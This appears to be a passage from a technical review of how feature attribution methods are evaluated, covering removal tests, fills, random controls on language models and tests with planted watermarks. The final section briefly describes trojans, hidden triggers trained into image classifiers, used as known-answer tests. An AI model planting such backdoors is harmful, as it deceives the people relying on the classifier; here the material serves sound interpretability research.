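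Retraining with the top pixels kept still produces a different model. To stay closer to the original, Cai and colleagues suggest adjusting only the network's last layer to the altered images. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is also about 100 times faster than full retraining.

### Labels that leak through the mask

Negative pixels may not be the only reason both ends of the ranking did well. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) point out that the shape of the painted-over area can reveal the label.

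In one thought experiment, a network must report whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution map highlights the object, so the removal step covers the left side with grey in one class and the right side in the other. The object is gone, but a new network trained on these images can still tell the classes apart by the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy stays at 100%, which is the worst possible result for the map, even if the map is perfect.

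The researchers express this in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left-hand side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the part of the mask's information that can't be recovered from the altered image. In the left-right task with equally common classes, the surviving pixels contain 0 bits and the mask contains 1 bit. If the fill is plain grey, the mask is visible, so the last term is 0 and the total is $0+1-0=1$ bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill blends in and hides the mask completely,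 the last term is 1 and the total is 0, so the retrained network can do no better than chance.

ROAR's random masks can't leak in this way because they have no connection with the class. Leakage therefore biases the comparison between random pixels and rankings that depend on the image. It raises the retrained model's accuracy for those rankings, which counts against them when the top pixels are removed and in their favour when those pixels are kept. Leakage probably also explains why the edge filter lost to random pixels, since painting over every edge in grey leaves an outline of the object.

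Rong and colleagues report substantial leakage for popular attribution methods on real images, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the same flaw. To fix it, Rong and colleagues propose ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the mask is hard to see. They found that this fill let them skip retraining without significantly changing the results, which saves up to 99% of the computation. It also made the ranking of the methods consistent, whether the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring pixels were removed first.

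Skipping the retraining also has the advantage of once again testing the network that the map is meant to explain. However, the test relies on the filled images being ordinary enough for that network to handle. Hiding the mask's outline also leaves another effect of its shape unchanged.

### Blurred maps and random blocks

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so if scattered pixels are deleted, a new network can learn to fill the gaps from the pixels around them. It can't recover a solid patch this way. A map that highlights compact regions should therefore do better in a removal test than a speckled one, even if it contains no more information about the network being explained.

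*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026), a workshop paper, tested this by blurring attribution maps before the removal step. Blurring uses only the map itself, so by the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, it can't add information about the network. If ROAR measured only that information, blurring could never improve a result.

In a two-bit counterexample, the input consists of two fair coin tosses, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and the label is $x_1$. The attribution map gives one feature a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. A third coin toss, which stands for the facts about the model that the map reflects, determines which feature gets the higher score. The removal step sets the top-ranked feature to 0.

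The random ranking removes $x_1$ half the time, and with it all information about the label. A retrained classifier does best by answering 1 when the first feature is still 1, and 0 otherwise. It is then always right when $x_1$ was kept and right half the time when $x_1$ was removed, so its accuracy is 75%.

We can now replace the first feature's score with the sum of the two scores, and the second's with slightly less than the sum. The original scores are always 2 and 1 in some order, so the new scores are always 3 and just under 3, and the first feature always ranks first. The new map is the same for every input and every model, so it contains no information about either. Yet the removal step now deletes $x_1$ every time and accuracy drops to 50%, which is a better ROAR result than the original map's.

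The trick works because the processing step always favors the first feature, which happens to contain the label. On photographs, a step that always favors compact shapes could have the same effect, since objects tend to be compact.

Song and colleagues looked for it on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (another collection of birds). They used nine kinds of map and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, which makes 81 comparisons. A light Gaussian blur lowered the average accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 comparisons with ROAR and 78 with ROAD. Replacing each score with the highest score nearby, which also makes a map blockier, improved 74 and 76. Some of the differences were small, and the 81 comparisons aren't independent, but a pattern this consistent is hard to attribute to chance.

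Earlier experiments showed signs of this. Grad-CAM computes a coarse map deep inside the network and stretches it to the size of the image. Khakzar and colleagues noticed that it did very well in ROAR because its smooth patches covered the object completely. Zhang and colleagues suspected that smoothness gave Grad-CAM its slight lead over their own method, and the difference disappeared when they smoothed their maps.

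However, an improvement after blurring doesn't prove that the test is wrong. If the scores of single pixels are noisy, a blurred map may identify the important regions more reliably, just as averaging several readings from an imprecise thermometer gives a better estimate of the temperature. The data processing inequality means that blurring can't add information to the map, but a simple ranking may still make better use of the information that remains.

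Random masks give a clearer answer because they contain no information about the network. On CUB-200, Song and colleagues compared masking scattered random pixels, as in ROAR, with masking a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy after retraining, in per cent.

| Share removed | Random pixels | One random block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
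| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

Neither the random-pixel mask nor the random-block mask depends on the network, yet the accuracies they leave after removing 90% of pixels differ by 57 points. A method that left 30% accuracy would do much better than removing random pixels but much worse than removing a random block.

Geometry explains some of this. A rectangle that covers 90% of a picture must span at least 90% of its width and height, so it leaves a margin of at most a tenth on each side. Even a rectangle that covers 50% always includes the centre point. Photographers tend to put a bird near the middle, so a large random block will nearly always hide much of it.

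Neither team has published a test of whether SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best in the original experiment, beat random blocks. Song and colleagues tested both methods, but against randomly scattered pixels, and they report the figures for blocks separately. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. They left explaining this difference to future work.

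The published figures allow only a rough comparison, between two bird datasets with different species and training. With 90% of the pixels removed, the SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rankings left between 5% and 16% accuracy on Birdsnap, no better than the 5% that a random block left on CUB-200. When only 10% is removed, a random block can easily miss the bird. At that level, the block lowered accuracy on CUB-200 by about 10 points more than random pixels did, while SmoothGrad-Squared on Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy on Birdsnap by about 19 points more than random pixels did. This suggests that the method finds the bird more often than a random block would, though it may not find what the network used to name the species.

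A stricter control would take each method's own maps and assign them to the wrong images. The masks would keep their typical shapes and sizes but lose any connection with the image. If a method beat that control, the shape of its masks alone could not explain its success.

Song and colleagues also measured the total variation of each map, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for a blurry map. Differences in total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. They recommend publishing total variation next to every ROAR result. Researchers still use ROAR to promote new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half the pixels by its ranking cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, lower than any competing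 method, and concludes that its method finds the essential features most accurately. That conclusion needs evidence that the maps aren't merely smoother. Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar images. It does, but they leave out the effect of the mask's shape.

### The choice of fill

The result of every removal test also depends on the fill, the value that replaces a removed feature. For example, consider the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+2x_2$ at the input $(3,2)$. With a fill of 0, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 4, so $x_2$ ranks higher. With a fill of 1.5, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1.5 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by only 1, so the order is reversed. Integrated Gradients with a reference input of 0 gives scores of 3 and 4, so it passes the test with a fill of 0 but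 fails it with a fill of 1.5.

ROAR had a mismatch of this kind because Hooker and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients against a black image but painted over the pixels with the average colour. With a black reference, black pixels always score zero, so a crow's plumage would stay in the picture until they had painted over every pixel with a positive score. Cai and colleagues warn more generally that a test is biased if its fill differs from the reference input used to compute the scores.

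*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) examines how much the fill matters for trained networks, using 11 fills that include black, the average colour, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. It covers two popular tests that involve no retraining. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels step by step and adds up the network's outputs along the way, so a lower total is better. The insertion test starts from an image made only of fill and restores the highest-scoring pixels step by step, so a higher total is better.

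In the deletion test, the ranking of the attribution methods changed drastically with the fill, so someone could look for a fill that favoured a particular method. The ranking was much more stable in the insertion test, but this was because about 80% of the score came from images very unlike the training data, such as those that are nearly all fill. The methods that score best are those whose first few pixels make the image resemble the training data again. The stable ranking therefore doesn't show that the test measures faithfulness.

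Picard and colleagues also prove that the problem arises even in linear models. With a fill of zero, the best possible ranking in the deletion test orders the features by weight times value, as Integrated Gradients and occlusion do. If the fill instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the best ranking puts the features with the smallest weights first. Such noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so disturbing a feature with weight 3 raises the output by 1.5, and the total is lowest when the smallest weights come first. Because of an error in their proof, they claim that the gradient's ranking, by weights alone, is best for this fill, which would favour the gradient and SmoothGrad, when it is actually the worst. Their broader point still holds, because the best ranking depends on the features' values with the zero fill but not with the noise.

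Earlier work proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which seemed to keep the ranking of methods stable. Picard and colleagues found that the ranking wasn't stable once they included fills that remove information more thoroughly.

They then looked for a better fill, one that would remove the information in the pixels but keep the image similar to those the network was trained on. Among the standard fills, those that removed more information made the image less like the training images. The network often predicted some class with confidence even when the image contained nothing but fill.

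Using a modern image generator to paint in a realistic background doesn't always solve the problem. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. An accurate map highlights the snow, but the generator replaces it with more snow to match the rest of the picture. The prediction doesn't change, so the accurate map fails the test.

They propose computing a separate fill for each network by searching for an image that drives the activity in its second-to-last layer to zero. This image looked different for every network they tried. It balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better than the standard fills did, although the search isn't guaranteed to find the best such image.

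## Random controls in tests on language models

Researchers can also run removal tests on text by deleting or replacing tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and measuring how the output changes. In recent tests on three large models, Integrated Gradients always beat a random ranking when researchers kept the words it ranked highest, but often did worse than random when they removed those words. There is less evidence on SHAP, and it is harder to interpret.

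### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues published ERASER, a collection of text datasets for evaluating explanations. It established two scores that most later work has used or adapted. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation highlights. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r).$$

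Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the highlighted words are gone, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain, so a low value is good. (Many later papers turn sufficiency round and report how much of the prediction survives, which makes a high value good.)

Neither score includes a random control. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a review being positive, and deleting the five words highlighted by an explanation lowers this to 30%. The explanation's comprehensiveness is then 0.6. If deleting any other five words lowers the probability just as much, the highlighted words matter no more to the prediction than words chosen at random.

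Explanations often pass on their raw score but fail against a random baseline. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) scored explanations of written reasoning, using reasoning steps in place of words, in 120 comparisons across ten models, six tasks and both scores. They applied two separate tests. An explanation passed the first if its raw score was above 0.5, and the second if it beat more than 55% of random selections. The tests disagreed in 53 comparisons, and in 49 of those the explanation passed only on its raw score. One explanation for a Llama model had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat only 19% of random selections. The number of disagreements depends on the two thresholds, which are arbitrary, but no threshold on the raw score would reveal that random steps do better.

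Raw test scores also depend on how many words a method marks. One family of tests keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method that gives higher attribution scores keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, ran such a test on film reviews. Random attributions scored 0.132 for sufficiency, where higher is better, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.089. But the random attributions kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18.

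To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. For example, if two words have scores of 0.81 and 0.25, the method keeps 1.06 of them on average. Taking square roots changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.5, which raises the average to 1.4 words without changing the order of the scores.

### Fifty random sets of equal size

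Basu and Chakraborty solve the problem of size more directly. Their method, ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation), compares each explanation with random sets containing the same number of tokens:

1. Rank the tokens of a text by their attribution scores and keep the top 20%.
2. Delete all the other tokens, or replace them with tokens from other texts.
3. Run the model on the result and compute how much of the original prediction survives.
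4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 50 random sets of the same size.
5. Report the win rate, which is the share of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than the explanation does.

For step 3, let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its prediction on the full text, $s(x_r)$ the score when only the tokens in $r$ survive, and $s(\emptyset)$ the score when the text is empty. The retained score is

$$\frac{s(x_r)-s(\emptyset)}{s(x)-s(\emptyset)}.$$

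Subtracting $s(\emptyset)$ removes any preference the model has for a label before it reads the text. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, and 0.50 with no text. The retained score is $(0.72-0.50)/(0.78-0.50)$, or 0.79. If this is higher than the retained scores of 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

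(The example keeps two words out of five, or 40%. At 20% it would keep only one, and a random choice would pick the same word a fifth of the time. ICE counts ties as losses, so a random ranking would then have an average win rate of 40% instead of 50%. The effect is negligible for longer texts: there are 4,845 ways to keep four tokens out of 20.)

A win rate of 92% on a single review is only weak evidence that the explanation is better than random. Four of the 50 random sets did at least as well as the explanation, so the formula that Basu and Chakraborty use gives a p-value of $(1+4)/(1+50)$, or 0.098. A random set would do this well about one time in ten. Conclusions about a method therefore have to come from averages over many texts, and Basu and Chakraborty used 500 per dataset.

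### Results for attention and gradients

The main experiments cover seven models: GPT-2 (listed at 1.5 billion parameters), LFM2 (2.6 billion), Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek (7 billion each) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The four English tasks are judging the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and of whole reviews (IMDB), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and sorting news by topic (AG News).

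Basu and Chakraborty tested attention scores and gradient scores on these models. The attention scores come from the weights a language model uses to combine information from different tokens, averaged over the whole network. The gradient scores measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's internal representation. Basu and Chakraborty did not test SHAP, and they left Integrated Gradients out of the main experiments because it needed too much memory on the larger models.

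Seven models, four tasks and two kinds of score make 56 configurations. The table shows their win rates when the researchers deleted the other tokens.

| Win rate | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 16 | 7 |
| 50% to 60% | 8 | 7 |
| Below 50% | 4 | 14 |

Of the 56 configurations, 18 did worse than random and 23 did clearly better. The best was the gradient for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, with a win rate of 97.2%.

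The count of 18 somewhat exaggerates the failures. Nine of these win rates lie between 45% and 50%. Basu and Chakraborty publish 95% confidence intervals for other configurations that extend 2 to 5.5 points on either side, so many of the nine may be no different from random. Only two of the 18 are below 40%.

The lowest win rate, 29.5%, is for the gradient on GPT-2 and e-SNLI, and it may be due more to the model than to the method. In a separate experiment with different prompts, GPT-2 answered 31% of the e-SNLI questions correctly, slightly less than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Rewording the prompt also changed the gradient's win rate on this task from 14.7% to 68.6%. But GPT-2 accounts for only four of the 18 failures.

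In one review, which called a film "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient for Llama 3.1 gave its highest score to "a", and every random set beat the gradient's selection. The plain gradient does worse than attention here, though it did comparatively well on the local questions of Bilodeau and colleagues. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, and deleting four-fifths of a text is a very large change.

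An explanation that highlights sensible words is not necessarily more faithful. In the e-SNLI dataset, annotators marked the words they considered decisive for each answer. For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty found correlations of only −0.02 to 0.03 between an explanation's overlap with those words and its win rate. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak relationship but not a strong one. So agreement with human annotators is poor evidence of how an explanation will do in this removal test.

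### Deleting words or replacing them

Deletion leaves fragments such as "gorgeous seductive", which are unlike most of a model's training text. ICE can instead replace the removed tokens with tokens from other texts in the same dataset, which preserves the length but can add misleading content. In the film example, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and the model's score drops from 0.72 to 0.61. The retained score falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%, although the explanation is the same.

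The win rate for attention scores on Llama 3.2 and e-SNLI differed the most in the experiments, at 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Attention scores went from one of the best explanations to worse than random. Replacement didn't sharply lower every explanation's win rate for this model and task, since the gradient's only went from 83.7% to 83.4%.

On the long IMDB reviews, replacement often made attention look better. The win rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8% for Llama 3.2 and from 52.5% to 75.3% for Llama 3.1. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it so badly that the model can't make good use of what is left.

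Such large differences are unusual. In 24 of the 28 attention configurations, the win rates for the two fills differed by less than ten points. In five, changing the fill moved the win rate across 55%, the threshold above which Basu and Chakraborty count a result as positive evidence.

They rejected a third fill for this kind of model because it performed so badly. When they replaced tokens in SST-2 sentences with a placeholder for unknown words, the win rate of attention for GPT-2 fell from 59.8% to 12.9%, which they attribute to degenerate outputs. If the placeholders made the model respond identically to many different sets, the rule that ties count as losses would push the win rate towards zero, however good the explanation was.

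Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two fills and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible, but agreement between two fills doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because both could make it look faithful for the same wrong reason. Their evidence that agreement can be trusted comes from a few cases, and they classed some of these as faithful because the win rates were high, which makes the check partly circular.

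Some of the paper's results also conflict, without explanation. For attention scores on GPT-2 and French reviews, with the top 20% of tokens kept, the paper reports a win rate of 15.8% in one place and 49.0% in another. Attention would be far worse than random if the first figure is right, but about equal to random if the second is. Individual figures from this work therefore deserve less trust than the overall pattern.

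### Integrated Gradients on words

An appendix to ICE tests Integrated Gradients on BERT, an older and smaller language model. The method's "significance rate" is 0% on all five datasets, which seems to mean it failed completely, but elsewhere the paper describes the method's results on such models as strong.

The statistics may explain the contradiction. If the rate is the share of texts on which the explanation beats random sets significantly after correction for testing 500 texts, the test has very little power. An explanation that beats all 100 random sets used for BERT gets a p-value of 1/101, the smallest possible. Under the correction that Basu and Chakraborty apply, no result can be significant unless at least 50 of the 500 texts have p-values close to that minimum. Integrated Gradients could therefore beat most random sets on most texts and still have a rate of 0%.

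Huang and Chan provide better evidence. They compared Integrated Gradients with random scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They ran the deletion and insertion tests, removing or restoring tokens in steps of 5%, highest-ranked first. At each step they recorded the share of texts whose predicted label differed from the original, then averaged these shares. A good ranking gives a high average for deletion and a low one for insertion. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

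| Model and dataset | Restoring: Integrated Gradients | Restoring: random | Removing: Integrated Gradients | Removing: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDB | 0.128 | 0.172 | 0.169 | 0.177 |
| Llama, SST-2 | 0.217 | 0.258 | 0.282 | 0.287 |
| Llama, BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.209 | 0.285 | 0.229 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 0.119 | 0.185 | 0.173 | 0.189 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 0.207 | 0.265 | 0.301 | 0.290 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.131 | 0.223 | 0.281 | 0.234 |

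Integrated Gradients beat the random ranking in all six restoring tests. In the removal tests, it won three times, including twice by a wide margin on BoolQ, and lost narrowly three times.

Huang and Chan found a similar pattern on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using their test with equal expected numbers of words on five datasets. When they kept the high-scoring words, Integrated Gradients beat random scores on all five datasets, averaging 0.60 against 0.51. When they removed those words, it beat random scores on two datasets and did worse on three, averaging slightly less than random (0.366 against 0.377).

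Hooker and colleagues got a similar result with photographs. Integrated Gradients did better than a random choice of pixels when they kept the tenth of pixels it ranked highest, but worse when they removed that tenth. However, they retrained their networks on the altered images, while the language models were not retrained.

Repetition in the text could produce this asymmetry. For example, a model might classify a ten-word review as positive if it contains at least one of two words of praise. Suppose an attribution method ranks one of these words first and the other last. If we keep only its top two words, the prediction stays positive, because one word of praise is enough. Two random words include some praise only 38% of the time. If we instead remove the method's top five words, the prediction doesn't change, because the word ranked last is still there. Removing five random words removes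 both words of praise, and so changes the prediction, 22% of the time.

Huang and Chan note that, on SST-2, attribution methods beat random scores mainly when the test kept or removed more than half of the words. They leave the cause open. It could be that the model needs context, or that the methods rank the top words badly. Integrated Gradients may also have been at a disadvantage in their experiments, because they approximated its integral with 16 points, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

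### Attributing whole sentences

Single words often mean little alone, so other researchers attribute a model's output to whole sentences of its prompt. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) gave language models a list of facts about a person and asked for a biography. An attribution method then had to select the facts that led to one sentence of the biography. Their own method trains a separate, smaller network on the model's prompts and responses, and needs no access to the model's internals.

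To test a selection, they reran the language model with only the selected facts, then with all the other facts. A third model scored how strongly each new biography implied the original sentence. The gap is the first score minus the second, so a large positive gap indicates a good selection. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the gap was 0.108 for their method and −0.244 for random selection. On Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the gaps were 0.228 and −0.283.

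They also tested GradientSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP that averages gradients at random points between reference inputs and the actual input. With a single reference input, as in this experiment, it essentially estimates Integrated Gradients. Its gap on Gemma was 0.160, also far better than that of random selection.

These margins probably overstate the advantage, because the gap depends on how many facts a method selects. If the sentence depends on one of 15 facts, a random selection of three contains that fact 20% of the time and the other twelve contain it 80% of the time, so the expected gap is −0.6. For a random selection of twelve, the expected gap is +0.6. Rezaee and colleagues use a random control that concentrates its scores on a few sentences, and they don't report matching the number of sentences to the number each method selects. A control of equal size, as in ICE, would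 show how much of the difference comes from choosing the right facts.

A simpler control, which matches the wording of each fact to the biography and ignores how the model works, did well in these experiments. When the test measured the original sentence's probability under Llama, word matching had a gap of 0.725, compared with 0.124 for the trained method. On the main measure, the trained method did better, with 0.108 against 0.060. Beating a random selection is therefore easy when the task mostly requires the model to copy facts.

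### SHAP on a model's internal features

SHAP can also score parts of a model's internal activity instead of words. As a language model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector, which it updates layer by layer. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the vector $z$ as a sum of fixed directions:

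$$z\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i.$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a "feature", and its activation $a_i$ measures how strongly it is present. The network learns the directions by trying to reproduce $z$ with as few non-zero activations as possible. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which suggests what it responds to but not what it does to the model's output. (Whether these features are themselves better than random directions is a separate question.)

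*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) applies SHAP and Integrated Gradients to such features in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, about a twelfth of the size listed in ICE. The autoencoder has 32,768 features. The attribution scores explain probes that classify the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from the feature activations. The researchers changed the features one at a time and measured the effect on GPT-2 itself.

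Their main intervention was steering, which adds a set amount to a feature's activation and lets the model continue. They measured how far this moved GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For 116 features, they compared the effects with the attribution scores in two ways:

- **Importance** is the rank correlation between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the effects, ignoring signs.
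- **Direction** is the rank correlation between the scores and the effects with their signs included.

A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 on average for a random ranking. Suppose three features have scores of 3, −2 and 1, and steering them has effects of −0.6, 0.4 and −0.1. The importance correlation is 1 because, ignoring signs, the larger scores belong to the larger effects, but the direction correlation is −1 because every sign is wrong.

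| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and Integrated Gradients, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural-network probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The three importance correlations for SHAP and Integrated Gradients are statistically significant, so these methods did better than a random ranking. But the scores account for only 7% or 8% of the variation in the ranks of the effects. None of their direction correlations is significant, although the plain weights of the linear probe, which require no extra computation, did predict direction.

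The failure on direction, at least for the linear probe, comes from how the scores were averaged. The researchers averaged each feature's signed score over 2,000 sentences, using 100 other sentences as the reference. For a linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 sentences and its mean activation in the reference sentences. Both groups are random samples of the same kind of sentence, so the difference is mostly chance. If the weight is 2, the mean is 0.51 and the reference mean is 0.50, the average score is 0.02. With another 100 reference sentences whose mean is 0.52, it would be −0.02. Unlike the sign of the weight, the sign of the averaged score therefore gives almost no information about the feature.

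Scores for single sentences avoid this problem, but they did not predict direction well either. Their correlations with the effects of switching off active features averaged 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

Some of the correlation between SHAP scores and effects could arise because the researchers pushed features with larger typical activations harder, and such features also tend to have larger SHAP scores. On the other hand, the scores explain the probe while the effects concern GPT-2, so even perfect scores for the probe could correlate poorly with the effects if the probe and GPT-2 use different features. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether probe attributions reveal what a language model uses than of whether SHAP is faithful to the probe.

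In this study, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time after the researchers added a short clause with a sentiment word, but only 52% of the time after they deleted such a word. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edit may also matter. The researchers read the features at the last token, and the added clause was right beside it at the end of the sentence, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere.

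## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

A removal test is hard to interpret because nobody knows which features the network uses. Some researchers therefore alter the training data so that a network can succeed only by using a feature they chose, such as a watermark, and then check whether the attribution map highlights it.

In one careful test, SHAP did better than chance but fell well short of what the researchers expected. In another, how well most methods do depends on how one measures the distance between their maps and the right answer.

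### Planting a watermark

Adding a watermark to every picture of one class doesn't guarantee a known right answer, because the network may ignore the watermark and keep using the original content. Early benchmarks had this weakness. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset and models in which some features were supposed to matter more than others. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network trained to name the background could still ignore a foreground object that correlates with it. They also trained a network on another benchmark, in which dogs and birds always had different backgrounds. The network reached high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone, and from both together, so nobody could tell which one a correct map should highlight.

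Their own procedure removes the alternatives:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and replace the labels with coin tosses, so that the birds no longer reveal anything about the label.
2. Alter every image with a positive label in the same way, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others unchanged.
3. Train a network from scratch and keep it only if its accuracy on new images exceeds 95%.
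4. Measure how much of the attribution falls inside the region $F$ where the alteration can appear.

A network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time, so one that passes step 3 must be using it. For step 4, let $s_i$ be the score of pixel $i$ out of $D$ pixels. The share is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}.$$

The region covers every place where the watermark could be, since a network can also learn from the watermark's absence. Zhou and colleagues expect the region to receive close to 100% of the attribution, whatever its size. A random map would give the region a share equal to its area, so the random level is 40% for a region that covers 40% of the picture.

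Researchers trained 100 networks using five kinds of image alteration: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. Seventy passed the accuracy threshold. The researchers then tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None consistently had close to 100% of its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. At those averages, a pixel inside the region has about 3.3 times the score of a pixel outside it.

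SHAP's success depended on the kind of alteration. It was most reliable on watermarks, where its share rose with the network's accuracy, as it should. But its share was lower when the watermark's lettering was smaller, and users need the most help with marks that are hard to see. The methods also often found a watermark more easily when it was present than when the network was relying on its absence.

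For SHAP, Zhou and colleagues used GradientSHAP with the whole test set as reference data, so the result is also indirect evidence about Integrated Gradients with many references. They did not test the usual version of Integrated Gradients, which uses a single reference input.

### Is 100% the right target?

A network can depend on the planted feature for all its correct answers and still respond a little to the rest of the input. Suppose its output is ten times a planted signal of +1 or −1, plus the sum of 60 background pixels, each +0.1 or −0.1. The background can shift the output by at most 6, so the planted signal always determines the output's sign and the network is always right.

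With a reference value of zero for every feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the planted signal a score of size 10 and each background pixel a score of size 0.1. The background scores add up to 6 in size, so the planted share is $10/(10+6)$, or 62.5%, even though every score is right. A user could still easily find the signal on the map, because its score is 100 times that of any other pixel.

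So a share of 69% doesn't prove that SHAP misreports the network's output. Zhou and colleagues want an attribution to show what the network's accuracy depends on. That is reasonable when looking for a watermark, but completeness doesn't provide it. Bilodeau and colleagues ask a different, local question in their formal version of the watermark problem, which is whether the output changes when the feature moves a given distance.

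A second experiment mixes up the same two quantities. Zhou and colleagues kept each bird's original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. For $r=0.8$, a network can reach 50% accuracy with neither source of information, at most 80% with the bird alone, and 100% with the alteration, with or without the bird. The alteration therefore adds 50 points on its own and at least 20 when added to the bird. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, which is at least 35 of the 50 points to be divided, so the researchers expected the map to give the altered region at least 70% of the attribution.

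The share SHAP assigned to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but this pattern did not appear for the other alterations. Many maps fell outside the permitted range, which Zhou and colleagues call concerning because the Shapley axioms are widely accepted. But their calculation divides the network's accuracy over many images, whereas SHAP divides the network's output for one image, so a different share does not violate the axioms.

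The researchers also planted words in beer reviews. They labelled the reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in those labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Networks trained on these reviews were right over 97% of the time. In the first network, the articles received 8.6% of the total attention score, barely above their 7.9% share of the words. However, these networks mix information from neighbouring words before they compute attention, so a high score on "beer" could reflect the article in front of it. Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those alone, found the articles almost perfectly. But when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, the models selected some of those too.

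Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to interpret a real model, by training a network that must use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it. This is a good precaution, especially if the planted feature resembles the kind of flaw the user is worried about, because a method that finds watermarks may miss a change in colour.

### A hidden trigger and a blank map

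A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that someone trains into a network, for example to label any photograph with a certain smiley face as a bullfrog. Trojans also provide a test with a known answer, because the tester knows the trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained two image classifiers to respond to patches as triggers, then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images containing the patches. The methods included Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP and occlusion. The right answer was a mask with 1 for every pixel under the patch and 0 elsewhere.

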